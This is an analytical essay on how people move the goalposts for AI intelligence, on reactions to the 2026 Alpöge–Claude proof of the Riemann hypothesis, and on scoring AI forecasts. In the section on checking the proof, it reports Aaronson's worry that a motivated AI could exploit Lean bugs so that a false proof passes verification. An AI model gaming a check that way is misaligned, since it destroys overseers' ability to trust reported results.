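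Chess is a clearer case of a test that people discounted after a machine passed it. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second but couldn't hold a conversation, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997.

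When Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), there was little point before then in asking whether AI should perform as well as possible or imitate people as closely as possible. Superhuman chess programs separated the two goals.

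Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, observed in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that this wasn't thinking. The same year, Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a similar remark, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. People now call this pattern the AI effect.

*Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reads the remark "That's not really AI, that's just..." in two ways. The speaker may reserve the term for general intelligence, in which case their standard has not changed. Or the speaker may have begun to think of the task in terms of its mechanism and stopped seeing intelligence in it. Many people came to see speech recognition as an ordinary tool after Siri and Alexa made it familiar.

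### Experiments on what people call essentially human

In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin published five studies on whether news of AI's progress changes what people think it means to be human. They listed ten attributes that AI shares, such as using logic and language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

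*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment, in which about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential. Further experiments tested other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Simply mentioning that AI was improving had the same effect. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

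People who read about AI didn't rate logic and the other shared attributes as less essential, though Santoro and Monin had also expected them to. These participants kept valuing the shared skills and put more weight on other things, whereas the usual accusation is that people stop valuing a skill once a machine has it. They were also judging what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence.

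Neither Simmons nor Santoro and Monin's own summary gives the size of the shift. An experiment with 400 people per group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so the shift could be small. The participants read about AI before ChatGPT made it familiar, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

There seems to be no published direct replication, and related research suggests that the effect depends on the circumstances. Xu et al. (2025) proposed that people who see robots as agents may play down the importance of agency in humans. Santoro and Monin looked for this kind of downgrading and didn't find it. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people who deal with socially and emotionally skilled machines come to see human employees as less human. That effect was weaker when the machines had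 abilities incompatible with being human.

Even if wounded pride does make people want harder tests, they may be right that the old ones were too easy.

### When a pass exposes a bad test

Chess was a proxy test, a task used as a sign of a wider ability that nobody can measure directly. A proxy test is unreliable if it can be passed without the wider ability, and sometimes people discover this only when a machine passes.

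Suppose that, before Deep Blue, someone gave a credence of 0.1 to a certain chess program having general intelligence. They gave the same credence to there being a shortcut that would let a program without general intelligence beat the world champion. With either the intelligence or the shortcut, the program would win 90% of the time, and otherwise it would never win. If it wins, their credence in its general intelligence should rise to 0.53. If they then learn that it only searches through chess positions, that credence should fall to nearly zero, and they should be certain that the shortcut exists. The next program's win will be no evidence of general intelligence, because a program without it would have been just as likely to win, so they are right to stop using chess as a test.

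But they should also become less sure about other tasks they thought needed general intelligence. Suppose they have named ten such tasks, and machines they consider unintelligent have since done all ten. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives an 11 in 12 chance that such a machine can do the next task. They can still say that AI isn't intelligent, but that no longer gives them much reason to predict that it will fail at anything.

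In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why tests designed for people may mislead us about machines. People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things. (Psychologists' idea of general intelligence comes from such correlations.) An examiner can therefore infer a lot from a few answers. But bar exams and IQ tests were designed for candidates who haven't memorized much of the internet, as language models may have. Mitchell thinks the models' abilities are "jagged", meaning that they do very well on some problems but fail surprisingly on others that look much the same to us.

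She also warns that a system can get right answers for the wrong reasons. A 2018 paper described a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because rulers appeared more often in photographs of the malignant ones. To rule out such shortcuts, she recommends control experiments like those psychologists use with babies and animals.

One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, and a model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

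This is good evidence that those models lacked some of the skill their original scores suggested, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't reason at all, because irrelevant numbers mislead many schoolchildren too. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated the Apple researchers' benchmark using 20 models and thousands of variations on the prompts, and challenged definitive claims that models do or don't have "genuine reasoning".

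Jaggedness should also make sceptics more cautious. If success on one task is weak evidence of how an AI will do on another, so is failure. A model's trouble with the kiwi problem would have been a poor guide to whether its successors could prove theorems.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends new tests on more general grounds. He says it makes no sense for scientists to settle on one benchmark for good, because they need more sensitive instruments as they learn more. That seems right, but having a better test doesn't justify ignoring every result from the old one.

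### The charge of perpetual scepticism

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already has human-level general intelligence. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, at the level of the Turing test. The second is expert work, such as Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make. The four thought the best models had reached the first two tiers.

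They had strong evidence for the lowest tier. In a Turing test run by other researchers at the University of California San Diego, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that this barely made the news.

Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines by the standards people use for one another. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They answer the objection that AI has no body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and the objection that it has no goals of its own by comparing it to the Oracle of Delphi,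 which spoke only when asked. They accuse some critics of a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", a phrase that the independent researcher Longmire quotes and partly endorses. Longmire argues that a critic's view becomes unfalsifiable if the critic dismisses every new ability and never says what would count.

*The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) compares such critics to Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, as imitation without real creativity. Wheatley plainly had the creativity that Jefferson denied. His mistake shows that someone can dismiss almost any performance as imitation, though it doesn't show that AI is creative too.

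*Nature* published several replies. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that the comparison with people is unfair because we don't fully know how human minds work, whereas we know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci thinks token prediction is enough to explain what the models do without mentioning intelligence. On this view, anyone claiming that a system is intelligent would have to show that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

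That condition looks impossible to meet. A language model does everything, including proving theorems, by producing tokens, so its mechanism will always account for its behaviour. By the same standard, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from humans, so humans don't have to meet the standard. But then the argument depends on where the concept came from, and nothing an AI does could affect it.

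In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of another reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that Chen and colleagues confuse benchmark scores with flexible competence in the real world. They cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. People and models often gave the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment and the models tended to sound confident. This criticism is useful because it identifies a difference that researchers can measure and that future models might eliminate.

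They are less convincing on mathematics. They discount AI's early proofs of problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly on the grounds that some had stayed open only because they were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, so they now need to give another reason for their conclusion or change it.

Other philosophers reject judging intelligence by performance at all. Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, imagines a look-up table so large that it contains a suitable reply to anything anyone could type. It would pass every written test without any intelligence. Maudlin says output alone could therefore never persuade him that a machine is intelligent, though he counts facts about how a system came about and how it works as relevant evidence. He hasn't changed his standard in response to a machine passing, because he never accepted this kind of test.

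Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares AI to stage magic. A conjuror's methods can produce only a simulation of magic, however good the tricks become, and Feser thinks AI's methods can likewise produce only a simulation of intelligence. He calls this a conceptual point, so no test result could count for or against it. Yet he also cites AI's mistakes as signs that it doesn't understand, and says fixing them only makes the simulation more convincing.

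### Telling learning from retreat

A critic who changes the test has probably learned something if they can show that the system fails at related tasks, admit that their old prediction was wrong, and name the new test before anyone tries it. Hofstadter did well on the first two, since Deep Blue could only play chess and he said openly that he had been wrong about what chess required.

Failure on related tasks is evidence that the system found a shortcut, so a critic who points to it isn't simply redefining the ability. Admitting that the old prediction was wrong matters because the prediction rested on a belief about what the task required, and other predictions may rest on the same belief. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) does this fairly well. They say that some familiar objections, such as the claim that language models can only interpolate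 between examples they have seen, no longer seem to prove much. The commenter would now look instead at emotional understanding and at what a system can learn without a body.

A critic who chooses the test after seeing the results can pick out failures, just as a developer can pick out successes. Suppose there are ten possible new tests with independent errors. A system with the ability would fail each one 10% of the time, and a system without it would fail each one 80% of the time. If the critic names one test in advance and the system fails it, that failure is eight times as probable if the ability is absent. If the critic waits for all ten results and then calls a failed test the important one, finding such a failure is only about 1.5 times as probable if the ability is absent, because a capable system has a 65% chance of failing at least one. With 50 tests, a capable system would almost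 certainly fail at least one, so finding a failure would provide almost no evidence that the ability is absent.

AI researcher François Chollet's ARC puzzles are a good example of tests named in advance. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and designed puzzles to test it. *Summits and Goalposts* gives the results. The best models at first scored around 5%, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. A harder version appeared in early 2025, and models took about a year to approach human level on it. The third version, released in March 2026, requires exploration and planning, and leading models initially scored below 1%.

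*Summits and Goalposts* defends these changes as progressive in Lakatos's sense, because each version states beforehand what would count as success. But designers choose puzzles that current models can't do, so a low score at launch is expected. The time models take to catch up is more informative, and both sides can forecast it.

Longmire predicted that AI's imitation of intelligence would level off short of genuine generalization, and took it as confirmation when scores on the same puzzles fell from 85% on the first version to about 1% on the second. If the models then approached human level within about a year, that recovery should count against the prediction as much as the fall counted for it.

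An exchange at Leiter Reports shows how two people can agree on a test. One commenter describes asking AI models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models drew good possums but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter blames their lack of experience of the world. Another replies that developers added vision to the models as an afterthought, and expects models to do the task almost perfectly within one to three years. If they do so without a body, the first commenter's explanation will look much weaker.

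Broader redefinitions of intelligence also need a test of this kind. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing AI with an individual makes little sense. That may be true, but to test whether it affects what AI can do, someone would have to name a task that only a social, embodied being should manage.

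### Lowering the bar for general intelligence

People who believe in AI's abilities also change their criteria, usually by requiring less for a system to count as generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that "general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones. Some proponents now use it to mean high benchmark scores, and others to mean the ability to do a large share of paid work.

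The *Nature* comment may have relaxed its standard partway through. It begins with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that it later treats the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans, although some human tasks involve moving and handling things. It is odd to drop part of a definition for favouring humans when the definition is based on what humans can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment also shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use for something close to superintelligence. A reader who accepts the claim about general intelligence could therefore come away believing the stronger claim about AGI.

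Longmire goes further and calls the pursuit of AGI a degenerating research programme, arguing that its supporters keep shrinking the definition to fit whatever current systems can do. The history doesn't entirely support this. Longmire treats OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as a retreat made in 2024. But OpenAI published that definition in its 2018 charter, when language models could do hardly any paid work.

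Proponents who lower the bar should meet the same standards as critics who raise it. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that by 2026 AGI would arrive and do any office job, and now says it has arrived because models pass professional exams. Their forecast was wrong, and they should admit it before announcing success. Chen and colleagues at least named a tier they thought AI had not yet reached. Nine months later AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and people can now argue about whether that was the kind of breakthrough Chen and colleagues had in mind.

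*Summits and Goalposts* cites an essay by Helen Toner, who thinks that "AGI" was a more useful term when AI was further from it. In about 2006, the term distinguished an imagined general system from programs that only filtered spam or detected credit card fraud. Today's models meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so saying that AGI has or hasn't arrived tells us very little without specifying which tasks are meant.

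## Responses to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis left little room for dispute about what had happened, so most of the argument since has been about what it implies. Some people who responded had said beforehand what such a proof would mean, or how soon they expected one.

### The proof and the checks on it

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 has an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The number of primes up to n would then typically differ from its expected value by about √n. The hypothesis amounts to the claim that the actual number of primes differs from that expected value by no more than this, apart from small factors.

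On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a more general version. He released 17.4 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument links many copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from a result that OpenAI released on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

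On the day of the announcement, Aaronson bet that the proof would stand but wasn't completely sure. Past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. He saw no sign of that here, and noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

The next day, the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

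- The statement of the hypothesis is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file from it.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the file.

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. This largely answers Aaronson's worry. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. He also records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the 76,000-line version passed every check on 26 November.

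### What forecasters had expected

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the central estimate of when someone would settle the hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July, and was still 2035 a week before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that reading these figures as live predictions is slightly unfair, because many forecasters don't update the dates they enter. He assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month earlier, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

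If forecasters thought the chance of a proof was the same every year, a median of 2035, nine years away, implies a chance of about 7% a year and just under 1% for the last six weeks of 2026.

The proof came with some warning. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. By October, AI had proved a weaker version, which Aaronson says has most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory. When a dinner guest asked him on 19 November whether the full proof was still several years off, he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

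One of the better forecasts came from a tiny play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, which gave a 20% chance to a proof by humans and AI together. The market also required publication in a prestigious journal, so the forecast may yet fail. Claude did much worse. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later recognized that its biggest mistake was not treating the question as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may already exist.

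### A sign named in advance

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Häggström gives an example from 2024, when the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and that if one did, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems".

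Naming the problem beforehand matters because AI might only be solving the famous problems that suit it. Suppose there are 20 famous problems. An AI that is strong across mathematics would have a 60% chance of solving each one by now, and an AI that depends on finding suitable problems would have a 10% chance, independently for each. If people name one problem in advance and AI solves it, the likelihood ratio in favour of broad strength is 6. If they wait to see which problem AI solves before calling it important, the ratio is only about 1.1, because even the weaker AI has an 88% chance of solving at least one of the 20.

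The ratio of 6 assumes that people named only one problem. If they had named three, and would have treated a solution to any of them as the sign, the ratio would be about 3.5. Häggström remembered the blogger Scott Alexander also naming the Riemann hypothesis in a 2019 essay, but when he looked it up, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP. Yudkowsky may well be right that people named the Riemann hypothesis most often, but nobody seems to have counted.

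People can also name a sign in advance and still choose a bad one, as Hofstadter did with chess. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should generalize to anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, not yet weapons-grade. Häggström thinks AI may be able to start improving itself within months, since AI research draws on much the same abilities as mathematics. These are also predictions, and if AI goes on proving theorems through 2027 without speeding up AI research, people who treated this proof as the warning should conclude that it was a poor one.

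Someone might reply that the problem was easier than people thought. Nate Soares, a researcher who warns of extinction from AI, agrees but says that finding much more efficient ways to build AI may also be easier than people think. His answer has some force, because the main evidence that the hypothesis was hard was that people had failed to prove it since 1859. But people have been trying to improve AI algorithms for much less time, and testing an idea often requires an expensive experiment, so the proof being easier than expected is only weak evidence that finding better algorithms will be too.

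The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has also been working on a different proof, a 940-page manuscript that he says is far from ready. If it works, it would show that a person could prove the hypothesis without Claude, and the proof by Alpöge and Claude would be weaker evidence that AI can do mathematics that people can't.

### Marcus's response

On 22 November, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but denied that it meant artificial general intelligence had arrived.

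Part of Marcus's case is that Alpöge, an expert in both mathematics and AI, guided the work for months. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI couldn't have found the proof alone. The proof does show only what Claude can do with a partner like that. But Alpöge's help may not have been necessary at every point, and by his own account he was trailing behind Claude at the end. OpenAI says almost all of its October results needed only one prompt, though none was as famous. If an AI system solved another problem of this rank from one prompt, Marcus would have to give up this part of his argument.

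Marcus's main argument is that mathematics has unusually good tools for checking results. Besides Lean itself, mathematicians have Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built up over years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing like it. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and he deserves credit for that. But the prediction didn't cover how far AI would get in mathematics, and there he seems to have expected too little. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis.

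Marcus quotes a remark that solving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's tax return. One could test this by giving the same contracts and tax returns to the model that found the proof and to an older one. Marcus should expect the newer model to do little better, and a large improvement would count against him.

He also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that people also use for programming and writing. The comparison can't settle whether the ability that produced this proof will carry over to other work, since that is what the two sides disagree about.

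Some of Marcus's smaller points went out of date within days. He called the proof "hardly elegant" because it was 250,000 pages long, but the next day Alpöge admitted that this figure was a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), and two days later Anthropic released the much shorter Lean version. Marcus also hadn't heard of any new techniques in the proof, although Alpöge's announcement described some of its ideas as new. It is too early to say whether other mathematicians will find them useful.

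Marcus adds that Anthropic's share price hardly moved. That is better evidence about the profits investors expect than about what Claude can do.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has traditionally been something mathematicians can grasp and share. It gives each of them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle they can check the proof alone.

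De Toffoli and Duede admit that mathematicians often trust one another outside their own specialities, and that published proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation of why such proofs still work is that someone could, in principle, turn them into formal proofs, with every step made explicit. Many people therefore regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof and adopt an ideal that includes understanding.

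De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is mainly about the proof's value to people. Mathematicians valued understanding long before AI could prove anything, so asking for it isn't changing the test after a machine has passed it, though it could look that way. The complaint hardly affects the claim that Claude can help to find proofs of very hard theorems, since a correct proof is no easier to find when nobody can read it. It matters more to the claim that AI can advance mathematical understanding, where their argument is the stronger one for now.

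The Association for Human Mathematics made a similar objection on the day of the announcement. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The checks over the following days addressed the doubt about correctness as well as any check could, but they did not help anyone understand the proof.

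That could change quickly. By 22 November Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. So far the guide only reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements. It doesn't fully prove any of them, and relies on the Lean code for the rest. If number theorists can soon follow a complete version and use its ideas elsewhere, the triumph will no longer be empty by De Toffoli and Duede's standard. If they still can't after several years of trying with AI's help, the complaint will look much stronger.

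### A refutation that spread after the checks

One response was to deny that the proof was correct. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, Singal (2026) traces how this denial spread. On 20 November, when experts had only begun to look at the code, someone said on social media that it had a potentially fatal flaw. On 23 November, two days after the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed the proof, the same person said that the code "does not prove Riemann". Several accounts with between 170,000 and 264,000 followers shared the claims. Singal reports that Marcus also helped to amplify them.

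Some doubt was reasonable on the first day. Suppose a reader put the chance that the proof was wrong at 10%. A result this famous will probably attract a claimed refutation either way, so suppose the chance of one was 80% if the proof was right and 95% if it was wrong. The claimed refutation should then have raised the reader's doubt only to about 12%. If a wrong proof had a one in a thousand chance of passing all the checks, the confirmation should have cut that doubt to about 0.01%. Repeating the claim on 23 November added almost no evidence, because a person who believed it would probably have repeated it whether or not it was true.

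The refutation did at least make a clear prediction that a proper check would fail, but the check succeeded. To revive the claim, someone would now have to show that Mathlib's statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis, or find an error that every checker missed.

Singal thinks the claim appealed to people who believe that AI companies constantly exaggerate, because a botched proof would have been a spectacular example. But sceptics didn't need the proof to be wrong, since Marcus's argument about checkable work assumes it is right.

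### An overreaction about P versus NP

Some people made the opposite mistake and updated too much. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week, traders on a real-money prediction market raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle it before 2028 from 5% to over 50%.

Moving from 5% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 19. A ratio of 6 would already imply that the two problems are closely linked, but it should have moved the traders only to 24%.

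Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but he also thinks 5% was too low and has no strong view on the new price. So part of the jump may have corrected an old mistake, and part may have come from rumours. Patrick McKenzie, who drew attention to the market, decided not to bet partly because he didn't think he had heard more than the other buyers. Mowshowitz also thinks the traders' 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days is too high, and their prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low. They seem to have moved too much of their probability into the next few weeks.

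### How far the proof should move belief

How much the proof should change someone's mind about other kinds of work depends on how they explain AI's recent successes. Suppose someone was considering four explanations just before the announcement. The table shows their credence in each explanation and the probability they would have given to a verified proof by now if that explanation were true.

| Explanation | Credence before | Chance of the proof | Credence after |
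| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some famous problems happened to suit AI | 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| AI is becoming very good at mathematics only | 0.25 | 4% | 0.32 |
| AI is becoming very good at any work a computer can check | 0.30 | 4% | 0.38 |
| AI is becoming very good at open-ended work too | 0.20 | 4% | 0.26 |

The last three explanations all imply that AI is becoming very good at mathematics, so the person's credence in that rises from 0.75 to 0.96. Their credence that AI is also becoming very good at other checkable work, such as some kinds of programming, rises from 0.50 to 0.64. For open-ended work, such as running a business, it rises only from 0.20 to 0.26.

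This person gave the proof only about a 3% chance, yet it hardly changed their view of open-ended work. The proof was equally likely under the last three explanations, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Credence in each of them rose only because the proof nearly ruled out the explanation that AI had been lucky with its problems. If someone had already lowered their credence in that explanation to 0.05 after OpenAI's October release, and kept the others in the same proportions, their credence in open-ended ability would have risen even less, by about one percentage point.

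Yudkowsky would presumably reject the 4% chance that an AI becoming very good only at mathematics would find the proof. If the methods that found it must generalize, such an AI would have been very unlikely to succeed. Lowering the figure to 0.5% raises the person's final credence to 0.89 for other checkable work and 0.36 for open-ended work. Marcus could keep 4%, because he thinks Lean and Mathlib gave AI special help with mathematics. If he had started with credences of 0.25, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, he would end at 0.19 for other checkable work and 0.06 for open-ended work. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether special help with mathematics could have been enough to find the proof.

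The proof should change views about how fast AI is advancing more than views about the range of tasks it can do. Suppose someone had a credence of 0.3 that AI was progressing in mathematics much faster than most forecasters assumed. If the proof had a 10% chance of arriving by now in that case, and a 1% chance otherwise, their credence should rise to 0.81. They should then expect other famous problems to be solved sooner, but the proof alone gives them little reason to expect AI to run a business sooner.

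A proof of another famous theorem would barely change the relative probabilities of the last three explanations. A sealed test of open-ended work would distinguish between them much better. If an AI with open-ended ability were eight times as likely to pass the test as one without it, and the model that found the proof passed, the person in the table would raise their probability that the model has open-ended ability from 0.26 to 0.73.

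## How to assess a persistent sceptic

Someone who still doubts AI's abilities after it has succeeded many times may be weighing the evidence carefully or ignoring it, and the two can look the same from outside. Outsiders can't observe the sceptic's credences, but they can ask for predictions, check old ones, see which bets the sceptic accepts, and watch what happens when the sceptic and their opponents try to work out why they disagree.

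### Asking for probabilities

Suppose a sceptic says that AI can't do real office work. An outsider could propose a test with a deadline and a judge, such as whether an AI system will, by the end of 2028, process 100 randomly chosen insurance claims with no more errors than the insurer's staff make. The outsider then asks how likely the sceptic thinks a pass is, and what probability they would give to AI doing most office jobs by 2035 if the system passed and if it failed.

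If the sceptic gives the insurance test a 30% chance of success, and would put the wider claim at 25% after a success and 5% after a failure, their credence in it today should be 11%. If they say it is 2%, they have to change one of their answers. If they would stay at 5% either way, the insurance test isn't a crux for them (a question whose answer would change their view on the main issue). They may have a different crux, so the outsider should ask them to propose one that has a reasonable chance of going either way. If only an AI that had governed a country for a year would convince them, nobody will test their crux.

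This procedure relies on people knowing how they would react. They often don't, as in Carlsmith's example of the person who expected GPT-6 to frighten them much less than it did. The answers are still worth writing down, because then it is possible to see whether the person later departs from them.

Ege Erdil is easy to assess in this way. His estimate of a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity has a three-year deadline, and his predictions about video games and laundry can be checked in 2027, so they will provide some evidence about his judgement well before the larger question is settled. The main difficulty is that he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%, would need to agree in advance how to measure whether ten years of progress had happened in six months.

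In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defends treating AI as a "normal technology" unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. He adds that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. An outsider can tell from this what kind of evidence to look for, but not how large a speed-up would count as a discontinuity. One possible threshold is Erdil and Kokotajlo's ten years of progress in six months.

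### Scoring past predictions

Once a question is settled, an outsider can score the answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Kokotajlo's 50% will score 0.25 whether or not there is a software-only singularity within the three years. Erdil's 15% will score about 0.02 if there isn't one and about 0.72 if there is.

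The score rewards honesty. If a person's real credence is q and they state p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

They can't change the last term by what they say, so they do best to make p equal q.

Most public predictions don't state a probability. A critic who writes that AI "may well" disappoint investors hasn't made a mistake if it doesn't. But an outsider can score many such hedges together. Suppose "may well" means a chance of at least 20%, and the critic has said it of 20 unrelated events, none of which happened. If the critic had been right about the chances, the probability of that was at most about 1%, so the critic was probably overstating them. The outsider should decide what the hedge means before looking at the results, preferably by asking the critic, since it is easy to read a friend's "may well" as 20% and an opponent's as 70%.

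Scoring also depends on who chooses the questions. A sceptic can build an excellent record by predicting that AI won't do absurd things, and an opponent can make anyone's record look bad by collecting only the misses. It is fairer to compare two people on questions they both answered.

A good record on other subjects may also be weak evidence of good judgement about AI. Scott Alexander argues that forecasting techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail for AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. AI solved one in September. Some of the experts he mentions deny that this shows a problem with the forecasters, and one miss at 5% doesn't prove it. But he says the forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

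The same scoring applies to believers. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. After that forecast failed, he predicted in August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old prediction with the date quietly pushed back. A forecaster can rationally push a date back, for example if they give a capability the same chance of arriving each year. But Musk gave no probability either time, so nobody can tell whether he was unlucky or overconfident.

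Readers can also mistake a forecaster's most likely date for a median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gained a note seven months after publication to prevent this misunderstanding about the year in its title. A forecaster may give their most likely year a probability of only 15%, and so expect it to be wrong. Anyone scoring the forecast should use the whole spread of dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited challenges by offering bets and planning thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

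### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

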